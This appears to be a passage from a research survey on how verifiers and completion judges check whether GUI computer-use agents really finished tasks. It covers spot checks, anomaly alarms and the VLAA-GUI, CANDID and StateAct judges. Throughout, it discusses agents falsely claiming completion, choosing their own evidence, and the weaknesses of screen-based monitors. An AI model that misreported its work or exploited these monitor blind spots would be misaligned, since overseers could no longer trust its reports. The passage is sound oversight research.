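Before the attempt begins, a verifier can limit the actor's choice of evidence by specifying the views it needs. For an email, it might require the message in the sent folder with the account name visible. For a setting, it might require the panel after the actor has closed and reopened it. The actor still navigates, and the verifier still reads only a few screens. Cai and colleagues let the actor choose the views, so their experiment doesn't test this.

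The verifier can also compare the submitted steps with the full list of actions. If the actor submits step 12 as proof that a switch is on, but clicked in the same panel after that step, the verifier has reason to ask for a newer view. This check doesn't require interacting with the software, but it too is untested with SmartSnap.

Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Task-State Governance* that an actor cannot certify its own work. In their system, a separate verifier takes fresh screenshots and checks them against a list of what should change and what should stay the same. It also needs visible evidence of each change, so a switch that was already on doesn't count as the actor's work. In a test on 36 tasks, the system met more of these conditions than agents that followed a plan, but it used more computation, and its verifier still depends on what the screen displays.

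Another possibility is to send an interactive verifier to a random share of the attempts. Suppose that the actor's evidence always convinces the passive verifier, that a spot check always finds the truth, and that a false claim exposed by a spot check costs the actor a penalty L. If the verifier checks a share s of the attempts, a false claim earns (1 − s) − sL on average. An honest admission, at 0.2, earns more when

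s > 0.8 / (1 + L)

The verifier would have to check more than 40% of attempts with a penalty of 1, but just over 10% with a penalty of 7. At VAGEN's average of 17.4 steps per check, the lower rate would add about 1.7 steps per attempt. This is only a calculation, and real spot checks are sometimes wrong, so a heavy penalty would sometimes fall on actors that had succeeded. In ordinary use, checking one attempt in ten would also leave nine in ten hidden failures undiscovered.

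The same number of checks could catch more failures if the verifier concentrated them on suspicious attempts. Kumar and colleagues built an alarm that detects signs of trouble, such as long attempts and repeated changes of plan, without additional model calls. At one setting, it flagged 42.3% of the failures and 6.6% of the successes. They used it to bring in a stronger model during the attempt, not to select attempts for verification. It is weak at detecting quick failures that show no sign of difficulty, which would probably include an actor editing the wrong calendar without trouble.

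### Building the check into the actor

Cui and colleagues left SmartSnap out of their comparison because its actor learns to do the task and to prove it in the same training. Unlike VAGEN, it can't be attached to an arbitrary agent. This objection is fair to the trained system, but less fair to the idea of asking an actor for evidence. The large models that produced SmartSnap's training examples submitted evidence without that training, so a capable actor may need only a suitable prompt and a *submit* tool.

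*VLAA-GUI* (Han, Tu and colleagues, 2026) adds a completion check to existing models without training them. The agent turns the instruction into a list of visible conditions and reviews the list at every step. When the agent reports that the task is done, a separate model call checks the current screen and the recent steps. It accepts the report only if there is direct evidence for every condition, including visible confirmation of any saving, exporting or sending. Otherwise, the agent receives the reasons for the rejection and continues working.

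In one case, the user wanted the slide numbers in a presentation to be red. The judge rejected the actor's first claim because the numbers were still gray and the file was unsaved. The actor then found a second slide template it had overlooked and corrected the color, but the judge rejected its next claim because the file was still unsaved. The judge accepted the work after the actor pressed Ctrl+S.

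The overall results are less impressive. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the check reduced false claims of completion from 105 to 91 on 361 OSWorld tasks and raised the success rate from 68.8% to 71.7%. With Gemini 3 Flash, false claims fell only from 102 to 100, and with a limit of 50 steps the actor did better without the check. The check helped much more on a set of Windows office tasks, where it raised the success rate from 11.6% to 32.6%.

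On a subset of 60 tasks, adding the check to a basic version of the agent also raised the average number of actions from 16.8 to 27.3, and model calls from 28 to at least 89. Some of the extra actions repaired mistakes, so not all of them were for checking. Adding the system's other components reduced the average to 19.7 actions.

Han and colleagues acknowledge that the check relies on visible evidence to judge hidden state, and that the screen can look right even when a file's contents are wrong or a save is unfinished. A weaker model may also accept nearly any claim of completion. *CANDID* tested a similar check on a locally run agent, and the check rejected only 15.2% of completion claims in failed attempts. Requiring several sampled decisions from the model to be unanimous raised this to 26.3%.

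*StateAct* gives its final checker separate access to the machine. The checker sees the user's instruction but none of the actor's messages or plans, and it has to find the requested file or stored record itself. If the only evidence is in a side file that the actor created, the checker rejects the claim and sends the actor back to fix the problem, up to three times. This prevents the actor from choosing the evidence, but the checker has to repeat the work of finding the result.
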